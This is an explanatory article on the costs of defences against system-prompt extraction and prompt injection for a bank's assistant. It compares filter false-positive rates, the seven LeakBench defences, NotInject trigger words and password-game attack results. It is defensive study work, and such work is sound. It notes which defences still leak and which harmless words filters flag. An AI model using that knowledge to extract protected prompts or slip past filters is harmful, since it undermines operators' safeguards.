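Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are extraction attempts, and its filter catches 95 of them, a recall of 95%. Nayan and colleagues reported false positive rates of up to 3.4% for AdvGuard in their mixed-query tests. At that rate, the bank's filter would also flag about 3,397 of the 99,900 legitimate requests, and its precision, the share of flagged requests that are attacks, would be 2.7%. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, the filter would flag about 100 legitimate requests and its precision would be 49%.

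If staff spent 30 seconds on each alert, the first filter would create 29 hours of work a day and the second just over 1.5 hours.

A test can hide this difference if it contains too many attacks. With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for the share of requests that are attacks, the odds that a flagged request is an attack are

odds = (r / f) · p / (1 − p).

For the first filter, r/f is about 28, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is an attack by about 28 wherever the filter runs. In AdvGuard's tests, where one request in ten is an attack, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 3 to 1, a precision of 76%. At the bank, they start at 1 to 999 and rise only to about 1 to 36.

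Pfister and colleagues ran into the same problem when they prepared their password-game data for release. They scanned about 280,000 prompts for personal information with a detector tuned to miss as little as possible, and it flagged around 700. A language model then narrowed these to 78, and the team read them and found personal information in only 33. The detector's precision was therefore about 5%, or slightly more if the language model discarded some real cases.

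A low false positive rate is also hard to prove. One of the defences in the password game blocked none of 1,000 ordinary prompts, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate reached 0.37%. At the bank, a rate in that interval could mean up to 370 false alarms a day. Even if a defence makes no errors, it must be tested on about 3,000 harmless messages to support a claim that its false positive rate is 0.1% or less.

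Some studies leave this cost out. Das and colleagues report low leak rates for their chunk-matching filter, but they list only measures of how much of the prompt an attacker recovers, not how many good replies the filter withholds.

### Seven defences on LeakBench

Yang and colleagues used LeakBench to test models on both harmless questions and attacks. They took 50 system prompts from real-world sources and wrote about 100 harmless questions to fit each prompt's task, roughly 5,000 in all. They also ran 200 attacks on each of the three models.

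The comparison covered seven defences. Four only change the wording of the prompt: one scatters rare words through it, another puts a long meaningless passage in front of it, a third adds a decoy prompt, and a fourth tells the model to quote only short sentences. The fifth defence is PromptKeeper. The last two, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, replace the readable prompt with trained numbers that should make the model behave the same way.

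The first number in each cell is the leakage score, from 1 (almost nothing revealed) to 10. The second is the usefulness of replies to harmless questions, also from 1 to 10, where higher is better.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 5.37 / 7.24 | 6.02 / 7.13 | 5.40 / 6.00 |
| Meaningless prefix | 5.66 / 7.40 | 5.63 / 7.42 | 5.67 / 6.26 |
| Decoy prompt | 5.51 / 7.11 | 6.20 / 7.21 | 5.25 / 6.30 |
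| Short quotations only | 6.08 / 7.63 | 7.09 / 7.59 | 6.39 / 7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | not tested |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |

None of the seven combined low leakage with high usefulness. The wording changes kept replies useful but leaked a lot. An ordinary instruction not to reveal the prompt, which the team tested separately, did about as well as the wording changes, with leakage of 4.73 to 6.14 and usefulness of 6.64 to 7.64. The results table has no row for an undefended model, so it doesn't show how much the instruction helps, but a lot still leaks with it in place.

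PromptKeeper lost usefulness because good answers to LeakBench's open-ended questions vary more in their probability scores than it assumes. In the earlier worked example, about 3% of clean replies fell on the wrong side of the cutoff. If the standard deviation of their scores were 0.4 instead of 0.2, about 18% would.

A customer who asks about a fee may then get an answer written from the dummy prompt, which contains nothing about the bank's fees.

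PromptObfuscation and SysVec lost usefulness for a different reason. Both learn to imitate the original prompt from a limited set of example questions, which cannot cover everything a complicated prompt does. In a later test with three working agents, PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of one that mainly kept up a persona, but did much worse on one with many rules and was unreliable on one that looked up documents. The bank's assistant has to follow many rules and look up documents.

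AREA, the team's own defence, keeps the readable prompt and had a better balance, with leakage of 1.40 and usefulness of 7.13 on Llama-3.1-8B. Training it requires access to the model's weights, which a bank that rents its model doesn't have.

GPT-4.1 assigned both scores in the table. The team fixed the model's settings to make the scores repeatable, but the scores could still be wrong. It is also hard to tell from an average usefulness of 4 how many customers were badly served, because every reply could have been mediocre, or many could have been useless and the rest fine. The average resembles a false positive rate only in the second case.

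The three models are small and dated. Yang and colleagues tested AREA, PromptObfuscation and SysVec on models with up to 72 billion parameters, and AREA still ranked highest for usefulness, but that comparison did not include PromptKeeper.

### Harmless messages with suspicious words

Input filters often make mistakes because of particular words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure this. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in known injection attacks than in ordinary requests, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 sentences using the 113 remaining words, and people checked that the sentences were harmless. A third of the sentences contain one of the words, a third contain two, and a third contain three.

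Words such as "ignore" and "cancel" can trigger a filter, but a bank's customers often use both in legitimate requests, such as asking the bank to ignore an earlier message and cancel a card.

| Filter | Flagged: harmless, with trigger words | Flagged: other harmless text | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
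| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard, the predecessor of PromptGuard 2, let through only three of the 339 NotInject sentences. It also flagged nearly three-quarters of the other harmless examples, so its problem goes beyond trigger words. Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a filter that never flags anything would score 100%, although Li and Liu describe a score near 60% as close to random guessing. LlamaGuard3 scored close to 100% but missed most attacks.

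The InjecGuard paper presents a filter of the same name. After a first round of training, the researchers gave the filter every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts that combined the flagged tokens, added these texts to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch. The false alarm rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. An existing method for removing such biases cut false alarms almost as much, but the filter then caught only 65.5% of attacks.

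The bank could do the same with its own vocabulary by running short, plainly harmless phrases from its help pages, such as "dispute instructions" or "cancel a transfer", through the filter to see which ones it flags.

Newer filters do better on these sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own LLaDA-Guard or for ShieldGemma. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. LlamaGuard3's results show that a low false-alarm rate on these sentences is of little use unless the filter also catches the attacks the bank cares about.

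Li and Liu warn that NotInject may understate how often filters block legitimate requests in specialised fields such as finance. But every sentence in NotInject contains a trigger word, so the false-positive rates measured on it are far higher than the bank would see across all its traffic.

### Attackers and users in the password game

In their study of the password game, Pfister and colleagues score a defence by a weighted average:

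V = (1 − λ) · Q + λ · R

Q measures security as the share of attackers who never succeed, and R measures usability as the share of legitimate sessions that finish without a block. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much serving users matters relative to stopping attackers. The best defence blocks everything at λ = 0 and nothing at λ = 1.

The attack data came from a trial in autumn 2024 that randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application, and shuffled the order of three middle levels. The game has no legitimate users, so the team borrowed 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public chatbot dataset. They also wrote 60 borderline ones, harmless requests designed to look suspicious, such as a question about how passkeys differ from passwords. These are the results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot:

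| Defence | Attackers stopped | Ordinary prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Short instruction and word check | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Short instruction and judge model | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Detailed instruction | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Detailed instruction, word check and judge | 78% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The combined defence appears to stop fewer attackers than the detailed instruction alone, but only players who had beaten all the other levels faced it. The team also put more work into the detailed instruction than into the judge, and warns against using these figures to rank the types of defence. The 26.3% comes from so few borderline prompts that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%.

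The contrast between the last two columns is more reliable. The word check, which blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", performed tolerably on ordinary prompts but very badly on borderline ones. A bank's customers ask about passwords and security codes every day, so their messages may well resemble the borderline prompts more than the ordinary ones.

In this table, the detailed instruction seems to have almost no effect on legitimate requests, but it shortened GPT-4's median reply by about 15% compared with no defence. The reduction was about 11% on the newer GPT-4o. Shorter replies can be better, but a count of blocked messages would not show the change.

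The team also tested ways to combine the word check, the judge and the detailed instruction. Blocking everything that any one of them flagged stopped 87% of attacks but let through only 62% of borderline requests. Blocking only when all three agreed stopped 15% of attacks and let through 99% of borderline requests. At λ = 0.75, the first rule scored 0.68 and the second 0.78, while the best rule, which blocked some combinations of flags and not others, scored 0.85.

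### When to block

Choosing λ is easier with costs attached. Let P be the probability that a particular request is an attack, C the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate request, and L the average loss from an attack that the filter lets through, counting those that the model resists. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − P) · C, and passing has an expected cost of P · L. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

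P > C / (C + L).

P differs from a classifier's score because it also depends on how common attacks are in the traffic. AdvGuard's classifier blocks messages that score above 0.8. Suppose that in a test set where one message in ten is an attack, 80% of messages scoring exactly 0.8 are attacks, which gives odds of 4 to 1. The overall odds of an attack are 111 times lower in the bank's traffic, so a message with the same score there has odds of 4 to 111 of being an attack, or a probability of about 3.5%.

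For the $75 fee rule, suppose a wrong block costs the bank $4 on average, because some customers then phone its staff, and a missed attack costs $6, because most missed attacks fail and the refund tool enforces the limit anyway. The bank should then block a message only if the chance that it is an attack exceeds 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. A message flagged by the filter with the 3.4% false positive rate has a 2.7% chance of being an attack, so the bank should let it through. With the 0.1% filter, the chance is 49%, so the bank should block it.

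Each filter would prevent $570 of losses a day, but the first would cause about $13,600 of damage and the second $400.

Suppose the system prompt also contains a credential that lets its holder issue refunds, and that the average missed attack would cost $100,000. The threshold falls to 0.004%. Even a message that has passed the first filter is more likely than that to be an attack, because five of the roughly 96,500 unflagged messages are attacks, or 0.005%. Applied literally, the rule would require the bank to block every message and switch the assistant off.

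A filter with higher recall could bring the risk below the threshold, but removing the credential is simpler. The model only has to name the refund tool and the amount, and the tool's code can add the key afterwards, so the model's replies cannot reveal it.

The same costs also determine λ. If each session is one request and p is the share that are attacks, minimising the expected loss gives

λ = (1 − p)C / (pL + (1 − p)C).

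For the fee rule, λ is about 0.998, so the bank should give almost all the weight to its legitimate users. A λ of 0.5 would be right for the bank only if a missed attack cost around $4,000. Filters tuned to balance security and usability may therefore be much too strict for an assistant with few attackers and secrets of modest value.

These dollar amounts are invented, and a real bank would struggle to estimate L. But the bank doesn't need a precise estimate to see that the fee rule and the credential need different treatment.

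### Tuning on the bank's own traffic

Pfister and colleagues recommend measuring usability on messages from the application itself, and the large gap between their two sets of harmless prompts supports this. The bank could run the filter on 10,000 past messages, remove any real attacks it finds, and set the threshold so that the filter flags ten of the rest. The estimated false positive rate would then be 0.1%, though with so few flagged messages the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

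A stricter threshold for flagging also lowers recall. The bank should measure recall again at the new threshold, using attacks written for its own assistant. The example keeps recall at 95% for the 0.1% filter, but a real filter's recall may be lower.

Next, the bank can run the filter on live traffic without blocking anything. The filter records the messages it would have blocked, and staff read a random sample of them. A few weeks of this would cover events that old data may lack, such as a product launch or a day when the card network fails and thousands of people write the same angry message.

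Staff should break the results down by language and subject. An overall rate of 0.1% could hide a rate of 5% among the 2% of customers who write in Polish, and those customers would rightly feel that the assistant doesn't work for them.

A trial like this gives little information about recall, because nobody knows how many attacks the filter missed. Staff can estimate recall by sending test attacks during the trial. Real attacks also get through while it runs, which is acceptable for the fee rule but would be reckless if the prompt still held a credential. The bank should repeat the trial whenever it changes the system prompt, the model or the filter.

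### Alternatives to a refusal

The bank can also reduce C, the cost of each mistake, by having an output filter remove only the sentence that reveals a protected fact. A customer who asked three questions then still gets two answers. A missing sentence can confirm a guess, just as a blocked reply can, so removing sentences is safer for accidental leaks than for requests to repeat text.

Another option is to regenerate the reply, as PromptKeeper does, but from a fallback prompt that leaves out only the protected rules. It would keep everything the bank is willing to publish, including its fees, opening hours and list of services. Most customers with a general question would hardly notice the difference, but the fallback could not settle a refund request.

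If a mistake then costs the bank ten cents instead of $4, the threshold for the fee rule falls from 40% to about 1.6%. Even the filter with the 3.4% false positive rate becomes worth using, because it costs about $340 a day and prevents up to $570 of losses. The tuning can also be somewhat less precise, since the bank can tolerate more mistakes when each one costs less.

Some customers will still be refused, and they need a way to appeal. The offer to speak to a member of staff can serve as one if it comes with every refusal and staff can mark the block as a mistake. The bank can then use the marked blocks as new examples for tuning.

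Appeals will undercount wrongly blocked requests, because many customers give up without appealing. Attackers can appeal too, so staff should follow the same disclosure rules as the assistant and shouldn't explain which phrase set off the filter.

### One blocked reply or a blocked session

C is much higher when the bank blocks a customer's whole session than when it blocks one reply, because the customer cannot ask again. They lose the assistant altogether, perhaps halfway through reporting a stolen card.

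Even a small error rate becomes serious if one flag ends a session. Suppose customers send ten messages each, and the filter wrongly flags 3.4% of them independently. The share of legitimate customers who lose their session depends on how many flags the bank allows:

| Flags that end a session | Legitimate customers locked out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.4% |

With 10,000 such customers a day, that is about 2,900 people with the first rule and 39 with the third.

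Blocking only after several flags can still stop persistent attackers. Pfister and colleagues took successful game attacks whose final message had passed every filter, and checked whether the players' earlier attempts would have been flagged. With the combined defence, a limit of three flags would have stopped 75% of these attacks. The test replayed old sessions, so the players could not respond by slowing down or starting again under another name.

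Repeated flags are weaker evidence of an attack than they seem, because a filter's errors are rarely independent. A customer who needs instructions for disputing a payment will keep using the word "instructions", and a filter that wrongly flags the first message will probably wrongly flag the next two. If one customer in 1,000 is an attacker and each flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 28, three flags in a row would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 96%, but only if the errors were independent.

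The combined defence on GPT-4 had a 26.3% error rate on borderline prompts. If that rate applied to all of a customer's messages, about half of such customers would reach three flags within ten messages. The bank should therefore count repeated flags on near-identical messages as one, at least until a person has reviewed them.

A session block is hard to justify for the fee rule. After several flags, the bank can instead keep the customer on the fallback prompt for the rest of the conversation and offer to connect them to a member of staff. If the bank blocks a session, the block should expire within hours and apply only to the assistant, so the customer can still log in and freeze a card.
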